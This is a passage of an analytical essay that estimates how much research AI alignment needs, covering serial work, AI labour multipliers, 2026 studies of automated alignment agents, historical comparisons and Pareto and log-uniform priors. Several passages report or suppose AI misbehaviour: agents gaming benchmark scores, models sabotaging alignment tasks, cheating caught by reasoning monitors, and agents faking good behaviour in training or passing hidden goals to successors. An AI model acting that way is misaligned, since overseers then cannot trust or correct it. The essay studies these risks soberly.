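Adjusting the total cannot account for research that takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, thinks this kind of research is the main obstacle. In his simplified example, alignment requires 1,000 researcher-years. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other hundred divide into four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of those sooner.

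If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If some researchers complete all 900 of the parallel researcher-years but their work also brings AGI forward by two years, nine tenths of the work is done, but the rest can no longer be finished before AGI arrives. Soares uses this example to argue against research that advances alignment and AI capabilities together, even when it seems to help alignment more. The example also shows that total researcher-years can be a misleading measure of progress. With the 10,000 researcher-years of the illustrative case, the field would already have done ten times the required amount of work and could still be decades from finishing.

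He expects long sequences because of the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks a field often builds up around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation learns enough from them to see the problem differently and replace them. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of largely solitary thought. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a very large field could not fit them into five years. The work of observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

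Readers of Soares's argument objected that his examples were all theoretical, and that engineering can speed up greatly when enough people work on it, as it does in wartime. One reply was that engineers need to know roughly what they are building, and alignment researchers don't yet know, even in principle, how to align AI. Another reader suggested that practical know-how might be enough to align moderately capable systems, which could then help align the next ones. Who is right may depend on what counts as finished. Handing research over to AI systems that resemble today's might mostly require testing and repair, while building safe superintelligence is more likely to require new concepts.

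Headcount growth is a poor measure of progress in theoretical alignment research. Of the roughly 600 people counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, only about a dozen work at organisations that McAleese classes as theoretical or as studying "agent foundations", the basic theory of goal-directed systems. Growth in language model work could double the total several times without adding anyone to this group.

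The calculation therefore also needs the earlier condition T ≥ L. If the shortest possible sequence, L, takes 15 years, the chance of finishing in the illustrative case again cannot exceed 25%. After 25 years of 20% growth, the total research effort would be enough for 99% of the difficulty range, and the chance of finishing would be just under 25%. With no growth, the chance would be about 9%.

Nobody knows L, so it should have a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to an L of three years or less, 40% to five years and 20% to fifteen. The sequence then has a 40% chance of fitting into the time available if AI arrives in three years, 80% if it arrives in eight, and 100% if it arrives in 25. Weighting these by the probabilities of the three dates gives 75%. This is an upper limit on the chance that the research finishes in time, because the field may also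 not have done enough work by then.

Faster growth cannot raise this cap unless the new people find a shorter route. A field growing at 50% would do as much work in five years as a field growing at 20% would do in about seven and a half, but research that has to be done step by step would still have had only five years. AI systems that reason faster than people might shorten the sequence, and L would then depend on how early such systems become both available and trustworthy.

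## Counting work done by AI systems

A projection based on headcount can be badly wrong once AI systems do research themselves. At 20% growth a year, the roughly 1,800 researchers in the illustrative case would become just under 8,000 in eight years, but that number excludes any research AI systems do by then. To include that work, a forecaster has to convert AI labour into researcher-years.

Counting AI systems doesn't show how much alignment research they do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Counting each agent as one researcher would add 30,000 researcher-years a year from one company, more than sixteen times what the whole alignment field adds in the illustrative case. But most of those agents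 are probably not working on alignment, and nobody knows how many would replace one researcher.

AI work is better measured by the human work it replaces. If ten people using AI make as much progress in a year as fifty people would have made without it, the team has added 50 researcher-years. The baseline should be people working as they do now, because alignment researchers already use AI to write code. If someone estimates the difficulty from the field's recent progress and then multiplies future effort by the whole gain from AI since 2023, they count part of that gain twice.

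### A multiplier on human effort

The simplest model assumes that AI multiplies everyone's output by m during the last w years before transformative AI arrives. If E₀(t) is the cumulative effort that people would reach by year t without the extra help, then

E(T) = E₀(T − w) + m × [E₀(T) − E₀(T − w)].

Suppose that transformative AI arrives in year 8 and that AI systems multiply research effort by 5 in the two years before that. In the illustrative case, cumulative effort is about 29,900 researcher-years by year 6, and people alone would add another 13,100 by year 8. The multiplier raises the 13,100 to 65,700, so the total at arrival is about 95,600 instead of 43,000. The chance that alignment research has finished by then rises from 32% to 49%.

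A fivefold multiplier adds only 17 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time because it comes late and makes the total work only about 2.2 times as large. Each doubling of the total adds 15 points when difficulty is log-uniform. With steady 20% growth, the multiplier raises the total by the same factor whatever the arrival date, so the chance for an arrival in year 3 also rises by 17 points, from 12% to 29%. For an arrival in year 25, the chance is already 99% without AI's work, so AI can add almost nothing.

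The result also depends on how long the help lasts. The chance of finishing before an arrival in year 8 would be 43% if the multiplier of 5 applied for only one year, and 56% if it applied for four years.

### The share that stays with people

A single multiplier hides the question of which parts of research AI can do. Suppose a project used to take one researcher-year, and a share s of that year went on things that have to stay with people, such as deciding what to test and checking what the results mean. AI makes the rest go a times as fast. The project now takes s + (1 − s)/a years of a person's time, so the speed-up is

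1 / (s + (1 − s)/a).

If people still have to do a share s of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however fast the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, research would go five times as fast if AI did the rest instantly, and about 3.6 times as fast if AI did the rest ten times faster than people do.

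The table shows the best possible result for different values of s, again with arrival in year 8 and AI help in the last two years.

| Share people must do | Highest possible speed-up | Cumulative effort at arrival | Chance of having finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 43,000 | 32% |
| 50% | 2 | 56,100 | 37% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 73,700 | 43% |
| 20% | 5 | 95,600 | 49% |
| 10% | 10 | 161,000 | 60% |
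| 5% | 20 | 293,000 | 73% |

Anthropic has already met this limit in programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

The share of researchers' time spent on checking can also grow as AI does more, because AI research may take longer to check than the human research it replaces. If checking used to take 10% of a researcher's time and checking the AI's version takes 25%, the highest possible speed-up falls from 10 times to 4 times.

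The formula also assumes that people whose tasks disappear can take up the remaining ones. An engineer who no longer has to run training experiments may not be able to develop a theory of goal-directed systems.

### What AI researchers managed in 2026

AI has done best on problems that people had already turned into tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failures of language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Some of this research took place at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

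For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model, saw how the result scored on three to five public tests, and then tried to improve on it. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a further test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

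Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for the same tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The people never saw their results, so they could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. A fairer test of whether the agents needed people compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference.

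These experiments cover only the part of alignment that public tests or automated audits can measure. People chose both the failures and the tests. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no test for an agent to improve on. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

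Agents did badly when they had to judge for themselves what would make a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

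Only one of the two questions concerned safety. It was whether researchers can break a language model's "personas" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing faults, which 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, except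 that this agent spent its budget too fast.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the scores were low enough that a more generous grader would probably still have rejected both.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, s was small once people had built the tests. It was close to 1 for the questions Kirgis and colleagues set, because the agents did the engineering but made little progress on the answers. If half of the remaining alignment work is open-ended in this way and AI doesn't learn to do it, AI can at most double the pace. For the multiplier of 5 in the worked case, that share would have to fall from a half to a fifth or less.

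### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's own figures cover much more research, but they are about AI development in general. Mint reports that the company estimates Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own. It based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

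The 26% is not a speed-up. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of people's working time and now took none, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

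Such estimates deserve some suspicion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR then examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This estimate is more useful than the company's survey because it comes from outside, but it measures progress in model capabilities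 rather than alignment research. If alignment researchers got a multiplier of 2 in the last two years, the chance in the worked case would be 37% instead of 49%.

### Whether AI could do most of the remaining work

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. At $4 an hour, $10 million would buy 2.5 million hours of AI labour, about as many as 1,250 people work in a year, not counting the cost of computing for experiments. The share of work left to people may also fall quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be informative.

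Dearnaley accepts that a large supply of sufficiently trustworthy AGI might contribute millions of researcher-years within a few years, more than the highest difficulty in the illustrative case would require. But he would still have people come up with ideas, plan, supervise, check and replicate, and he expects such high-stakes safety work to need a great deal of all of these. If alignment required 1,000,000 researcher-years and people had to do a tenth of it, they would have to do 100,000 researcher-years of work, ten times what the field has done so far.

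Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the checking may be especially hard to hand over to AI. Someone has to judge whether the next AI system is safe, and releasing it to find out would be reckless. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it proves. People often judge this kind of evidence badly. An AI trained on their approval will learn to produce research that looks right to them, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they miss, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

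The errors may also coincide. Suppose ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. Agents with the same training are more likely than separate human teams to share such an assumption without anyone noticing.

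AI might also help with the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. But the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it may have been unable to tell good research from bad. Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods that split a hard judgement into parts that people can check more easily. Some of the parts would still be matters of judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods can combine the parts correctly when the errors in them are related.

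Dearnaley is also unwilling to let AGI align itself unsupervised, partly because misaligned models have already sabotaged alignment coding tasks in experiments. The risk of failure accumulates in any plan where each AI system helps to align the next. If each hand-over had a 95% chance of going well (an invented figure), the chance that five in a row would all go well is 77%.

Chen and colleagues tried one such hand-over. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but an audit for ten known failures could easily miss a model that was hiding its aims.

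Even trustworthy AI labour may not help alignment catch up. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has argued that if AI does most AI research before it becomes dangerous, it will speed up capability research too. If alignment is behind at that point, it stays behind unless it gains more from AI than capability research does. In the worked case, a fivefold speed-up of both would compress the last two years into about five months, and the chance of finishing would be 31%, no better than without AI.

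Gao considers two ways alignment might gain more. Capability research may depend more on computing hardware, so extra researchers, human or AI, would speed it up less. Companies could also move their AI researchers to alignment. According to Mint, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Raising that 12% to 60% would by itself be a fivefold increase. Gao doubts this will happen, because companies now give alignment a low priority, and the companies that together hold most of the world's AI research capacity would have to change their priorities. He says he is not very confident in the argument as a whole.

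Capability research may well gain more from automation than safety research does, since it is usually easy to measure whether a model has become more capable. But there is little data on this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

A forecaster who finds both sides plausible can assign probabilities to several multipliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the multiplier in the last two years has a 50% chance of being 1.5, a 30% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 10. If transformative AI arrives in year 8, the chances of finishing are 35%, 42% and 60%, and their weighted average is 42%. If there is also a 15% chance that unnoticed errors make the result worthless, the figure falls to 36%, only four points higher than with no extra help from AI.

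## Estimating how much of the problem is already solved

Someone who cannot say how many researcher-years alignment requires may still have a view on how far researchers have got. If f is the fraction of the required work that they have done, and E(0) is the effort they have spent so far, then

D = E(0) / f.

In the illustrative case, people have spent 10,000 researcher-years. The whole job takes 100,000 researcher-years if that is 10% of the work, and 50,000 if it is 20%. The percentage has to be a share of the total work, not the share of known problems that have solutions or the probability that the next AI system will be safe.

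| Fraction done | Required effort | Still to do | Years to finish at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25,000 | 15,000 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 12.6 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 190,000 | 16.4 |
| 2% | 500,000 | 490,000 | 21.5 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 25.3 |

Errors in the estimated fraction matter more when the fraction is small. If a forecaster says 10% and is off by five percentage points in either direction, the required effort could be anywhere from 67,000 to 200,000 researcher-years. The same error around 50% gives a range of only about 18,000 to 22,000. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether a young field is 3% or 6% done, yet the lower figure doubles the required effort and adds almost four years.

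Averaging the fractions first also gives the wrong answer. If 5% and 15% seem equally likely, the average fraction is 10%, which implies a total difficulty of 100,000 researcher-years. But 5% implies 200,000 and 15% implies about 67,000, and the average of those is about 133,000. It is better to convert each fraction separately and keep both results.

The illustrative case already implies an estimate of f. If the difficulty is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, then between 1% and 100% of the work is done, with 10% as the middle estimate and a 20% chance that at least 40% is done.

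### Comparison with past projects

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the question, open since 1971, of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) The idea, as *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains, is that nobody knows the true level, so research improves the odds by dealing with progressively harder possibilities.

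The scale has no units. Dearnaley (2026) tried to supply some in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, which also contains his tally of past effort. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus model estimate the labour that went into each project, so the figures below are rough. The last column is calculated from the 10,000 researcher-years in the illustrative case.

| Project | What the estimate covers | Person-years | Fraction of alignment done if it takes as much |
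|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | People who worked mainly on safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 33% to 67% |
| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903 to 1972 | All the engineering | About 3.5 million | 0.3% |
| P versus NP, 1971 to now | Work so far, with no solution yet | 3,000 to 6,000 | Unknown |

The largest item in the steam-engine total is boiler inspection, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. The model's explanation was roughly 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, but that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The mismatch may be because there were far fewer inspectors in the early decades, but the total could still plausibly be off by a factor of two or three.

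To place alignment on the scale, Dearnaley looked at the state of each project when it had used as much effort as alignment has so far. Steam-engine safety had used 3,600 person-years, the low end of his tally for alignment, by about 1870. Engineers had the safety valve, physicists had the first two laws of thermodynamics, and boiler inspections had begun about a decade earlier. The outline of a solution was clear, but 75% to 88% of the work remained. He thinks an optimist might say the same of alignment today. At 10,000 person-years, however, steam-engine safety was nearly finished, and very few alignment researchers would say that about their field. He concludes that alignment is probably the harder problem.

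Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945, when the best rocket was the German V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, four years before NASA's programmes began. Most informed observers in 1954 would have said a moon landing was decades or generations away. Dearnaley feels alignment is further along than that, so he places it below Apollo in difficulty. One of his reasons is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build AGI and control it, whereas nobody made a comparable bet on moon rockets in 1954. This is weak evidence about alignment, because investors may expect AI to be profitable or may not have thought much about control.

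The two figures also count different work. The steam-engine figure leaves out the work of making engines run, while the rocketry figure includes all the work, because he found it hard to separate safety from reaching the moon at all. If safety had been 5% of rocketry (an invented share), the comparable figure would be about 175,000 person-years, and alignment could easily take more. Both projects were also eventually finished, so comparing alignment only with projects like these assumes that it can be finished too.

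Even if Dearnaley has placed alignment correctly, "harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo" covers a range from about 30,000 to 3.5 million researcher-years. The geometric mean is about 320,000, which would make alignment 3% done. The upper end is more than three times the highest difficulty in the illustrative case, so that case assigns no probability to a problem as large as Apollo.

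P versus NP doesn't fit on a scale of effort. Researchers have ruled out three general lines of attack on it, and some hope that two newer ones will work. Dearnaley guesses "very arbitrarily" that this progress amounts to between a tenth and a half of the problem, and arrives at a total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. On that estimate, P versus NP would take about as much work as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo, even though Olah's scale puts it beyond both. It is hard because few people are able to work on it, and more money would not produce many others. In this calculation, a problem like that may have a modest D and a very long L, the shortest time in which anyone could complete the necessary sequence of steps.

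Dearnaley thinks alignment would belong in this class only if most current work were useless for controlling superintelligence and success depended on an abstract advance that almost nobody is pursuing. He doubts both, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing faults, though he says he cannot rule it out.

### A checklist of subproblems

Going through the problems one by one gives a narrower answer. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster. Dearnaley looks for concerns on that list that have shrunk since, and thinks most of it still applies.

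Some concerns have shrunk because language models are unlike the AI that people used to imagine. Researchers had worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough to train a system on them. Dearnaley guesses that even a passable description would fill about a gigabyte, which is too much to write by hand, but language models learn most of it from ordinary text. Another worry was that an AI might use concepts that people could not understand. This worry is less pressing for a system that learned its concepts from human writing and can explain them in conversation.

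In other cases researchers made progress themselves. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. In one experiment that Dearnaley cites, a model monitoring a stronger one caught 60% of its attempts to cheat on its training tasks when it saw only the stronger model's actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. By June, several teams had explained why and found how to reverse it.

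His overall estimate is "about 10%, maybe 20% if you discount grunt-work". He calls this a gut feeling and wishes he had something better, but he is "rather certain" that the field is not 40% done. The illustrative case gives a 20% chance that it is, so a reader who shares his certainty would need to revise that case.

The 10% and the 20% are shares of different totals. They are consistent if routine work makes up half of the 100,000 researcher-years and all of the 10,000 spent so far went into the other 50,000. Dearnaley has in mind routine work like boiler inspection, which reliable AI systems might take over within a few years. Someone who uses the 20% therefore assumes that AI will do the routine half of the job, so adding a multiplier for AI's help with that half would count the help twice.

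His fractions, combined with his full range for past effort, give a required effort of between 18,000 and 270,000. The low end overlaps with the effort for steam-engine safety, and even the high end is less than a tenth of the effort for rocketry. This fits where he placed alignment on Olah's scale, but he made both judgements, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

One reader objected that researchers today get more done in a year than those in the nineteenth century did, thanks to better tools and faster communication. Dearnaley replied that he based his 10% mainly on progress over about the last five years, when researchers already had these advantages. That is a fair defence of the 10%, but the objection still applies to the comparison with steam engines.

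A checklist can also include only problems that somebody has thought of. Dearnaley recalls almost no discussion among alignment researchers before 2017 of how easily users might talk an AI out of its good behaviour. Companies have since found this very hard to prevent. If the 2022 list is missing other problems of this size, ticking off its entries will overstate the fraction of the problem already solved.

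When a problem turns out not to need solving, the total effort required falls without anyone having done the work. Suppose alignment seemed to need 100,000 researcher-years, of which 10,000 had been completed. If 20,000 of the total were for writing down human values, and language models made that work unnecessary, the total would fall to 80,000 and the field would be 12.5% done instead of 10%. But if 2,000 of the completed researcher-years had gone into writing down human values, only 8,000 would count towards the new total, and the field would still be 10% done.

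### Fractions that other researchers have stated

Several independent estimates of f would be more useful than one person's, but researchers seldom state a fraction. They more often give a probability of catastrophe, which can't be converted into a fraction done because it also depends on when AI arrives and how carefully companies and governments behave.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, wrote that current models were pretty well aligned. He imagined working out what a mind would want if it could think further and better, and said he would probably choose the result for Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over the result for a median human, though it would be close. In the discussion of the paper, a critic replied that the model had really covered "not more than one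 millionth" of the distance to a median human.

If f were a millionth, the formula would give a required effort of 10 billion researcher-years, more than a year's work from everyone alive. But the critic was deliberately echoing an old put-down of an early AI program, not estimating labour. The figure describes how far one model's values are from human ones, and a single good idea might cover most of that distance, so it can't be used as a value of f. It does show how little agreement there is. Two people who have thought about alignment for years looked at the same model, and one saw rough parity while the other saw almost no progress.

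Part of the gap comes from different readings of the question. Hubinger pointed out that Claude might defer to what people would want on reflection. His critic accepted that the result would then be close to ideal, but said that one could get the same from a rock with "ask Evan" written on it. They disagreed about whether Claude's good behaviour is evidence that researchers know how to produce good values. Anyone surveying experts about f would have to settle this first, or respondents would be answering different questions.

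For now, the usable figure is Dearnaley's 10% to 20%, which is the considered guess of one person who has followed the subject since 2009.

### Where the remaining work may be

Counting solved problems gives the right fraction of alignment completed only if each problem is weighted by the work it takes. Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years getting halfway through nine of ten subproblems and have not started the tenth. If all ten take the same amount of work, alignment is 45% done and requires about 22,000 researcher-years in total. If the tenth takes 90% of the work, alignment is 5% done and requires 200,000.

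Cotton-Barratt warned of this situation, in which one sub-question accounts for nearly all the difficulty. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, he also explains why the first few sub-questions are a poor guide to the rest. Researchers tend to solve the easier parts of a problem first, and those parts vary much more than the pages of a book, where an editor who has proofread ten pages can predict quite well how long the whole will take. Nobody therefore knows the weights, and a forecaster who fills them in is still guessing the difficulty, one piece at a time.

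The last part of the work may also take disproportionately long. Dearnaley quotes a version of an old engineering joke that the last 20% of a job takes as long as the first 80%, so someone at the 80% mark would be only halfway through.

In his historical estimate for rocketry, NASA's programmes from 1958 onwards account for about 97% of the labour. The remaining 3% covers everything earlier, including the theory, the V-2 and most of the early American missiles. In his estimate for steam engines, about 95% of the labour went into inspection, materials testing and safety codes after 1850. An engineer in 1850 who already had a working safety valve could easily have believed the job was half finished.

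Dearnaley expects alignment to have a stage like this, in which researchers know roughly what to do and spend a long time reducing the chance of failure to a tolerable level. He is certain the field is not close to it. He has tried to allow for this stage in his 10%. Other people may give a higher figure because they are thinking only of the missing ideas, and their answers need adjusting before they go into the formula.

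How much this matters depends on what "finished" means. If it means being ready to hand research over to AI systems, the final stage could be much shorter, because failures might not need to be as rare as they would before releasing a superintelligence.

### Whether progress on today's models counts

Hubinger thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. If the only remaining task were to train away bad behaviour that people can readily detect, alignment would be trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and he would expect developers to succeed. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo program, and that there has been little evidence against this. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a 2026 reply, disputes his expectation of success even in the easier case, arguing that governments and AI developers are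 not taking the risk of extinction seriously enough.

One of the problems he means is supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. When he wrote, people could still learn what a model had done by reading the record, though a long one took a while, so they could find a fault, fix it and check the result. They can't do that once a model does things people cannot follow. By 2026, agents were already doing research for days at a time, so supervision may not stay this easy for much longer.

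Another part of the problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent | 5% to 10% | Looked unlikely, and he lowered it to 1% to 5% |
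| Further training brings out a malicious character | 10% to 15% | It happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20% to 25% | Hardly tested, because there had been little such training |

The evidence has mostly removed the concern he had always thought least serious, but the success of today's methods has the least bearing on the one he rated highest. He argues that companies will want AI that can, for example, run a business for years, and that training for such a task rewards gathering resources and influence and tends to produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. If those goals are the wrong ones, the agent has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes them, and its trainers can then learn very little from its good behaviour.

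In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that simple methods of supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that many things start to break down once models are far more capable than people.

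Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who, according to Transformer, left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, replies that some of the evidence does bear on the hard problems. Older theories predicted that intelligent machines would be ruthless optimisers and would surpass the human level almost immediately. Neither has happened, and he thinks this should lower confidence in the rest of those theories. He also expects developers to be able to fail many times and learn from it. In his view, each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, so a well-aligned one can help supervise its successor, and developers never face the hard problem all at once.

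Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working. He worries that if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between successive models will grow too, making each hand-over harder than the one before. A misaligned model could also quietly pass its own goals on to the successor it was helping to align, without needing to seize power itself.

Disagreement about whether later models will need fundamentally new work can change the estimated effort by a factor of ten, even among people who agree on what researchers have achieved. Suppose everyone accepts that researchers have done 40% of the work that today's models need (an invented figure). Someone who thinks later models will need nothing fundamentally new would estimate that alignment is 40% done and takes 25,000 researcher-years in total. Someone who thinks today's models account for only a tenth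 of the work would estimate that it is 4% done and takes 250,000.

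## Choosing a probability distribution for the work required

Any estimate of the work required, such as 25,000 or 250,000 researcher-years, is uncertain, so the calculation needs a probability distribution over the possible amounts.

The illustrative case fails Cotton-Barratt's test for an unknown order of magnitude, because it gives one tenfold range of difficulty more than 30% of the probability. But in his essay for the Global Priorities Project, he meant the test to apply to what someone believed before the work began. Suppose a forecaster in 2001 had thought the difficulty was log-uniform between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold range would have had a probability of 25%, which passes the test. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, only the top two ranges would remain, with 50% each. The illustrative case can therefore describe someone who started out knowing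 very little about the difficulty.

Cotton-Barratt also expects the probabilities to form a fairly smooth curve with one peak, unless people have distinct ideas about how the task will get done. Some alignment researchers have such ideas. Someone who thinks today's methods will either nearly suffice or prove useless might reasonably draw a curve with two peaks.

### Ignorance of scale and the Pareto distribution

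Suppose someone has no idea whether alignment takes a thousand researcher-years or a billion. The chance that the job takes more than twice the effort so far should then be the same after 100 researcher-years as after 10,000. The same should hold for three times the effort, or any other multiple, and only a power law has this property. If people have spent z researcher-years without finishing, the chance that the difficulty exceeds some larger amount c is

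Pr(D > c) = (z/c)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution, and its shape parameter, α, sets how heavy the tail is. If z researcher-years of work have not finished the job, the chance that the next one will is about α/z, or one in 10,000 if α is 1 and z is 10,000. With the same z and α = 1, there is a 50% chance that doubling the total will be enough and a 1% chance that the job requires more than 1,000,000 researcher-years. With α = 0.25, those two chances are 16% and 32%.

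If α is 1 or less, the average difficulty is infinite. With α = 1, difficulties between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years contribute about 6,900 researcher-years to the average. Difficulties between 20,000 and 40,000 are half as likely but twice as large, so they contribute the same amount, and so does every later doubling. The chance of finishing is still well defined, and the median is only 20,000. But the average is unsuitable for comparisons or budgets, because it depends entirely on implausibly large values.

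Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he replied that he wasn't really defending that distribution and referred the reader to *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) for fuller arguments. That paper relies partly on Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. According to *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), applying the rule to continuous effort gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

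Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. This is because it puts a lot of probability just ahead of the present, which is a reason for urgency if the forecast is about AGI but for optimism if it is about the difficulty of alignment. With α = 1, there would be a 60% chance that the difficulty is below 25,000 researcher-years, and therefore that alignment is already at least 40% done. Dearnaley was fairly sure that less than 40% of the work is done.

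### A fixed range and the log-uniform distribution

A forecaster who can name a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y, can spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the share of the range that they have covered:

Pr(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

For the forecaster of 2001, the chance of finishing within 10,000 researcher-years was ln 100 / ln 10,000, or 50%. Once people have spent z without success, the difficulty must lie between z and y, and the chance that it is at most c becomes

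Pr(D ≤ c, given D > z) = ln(c/z) / ln(y/z).

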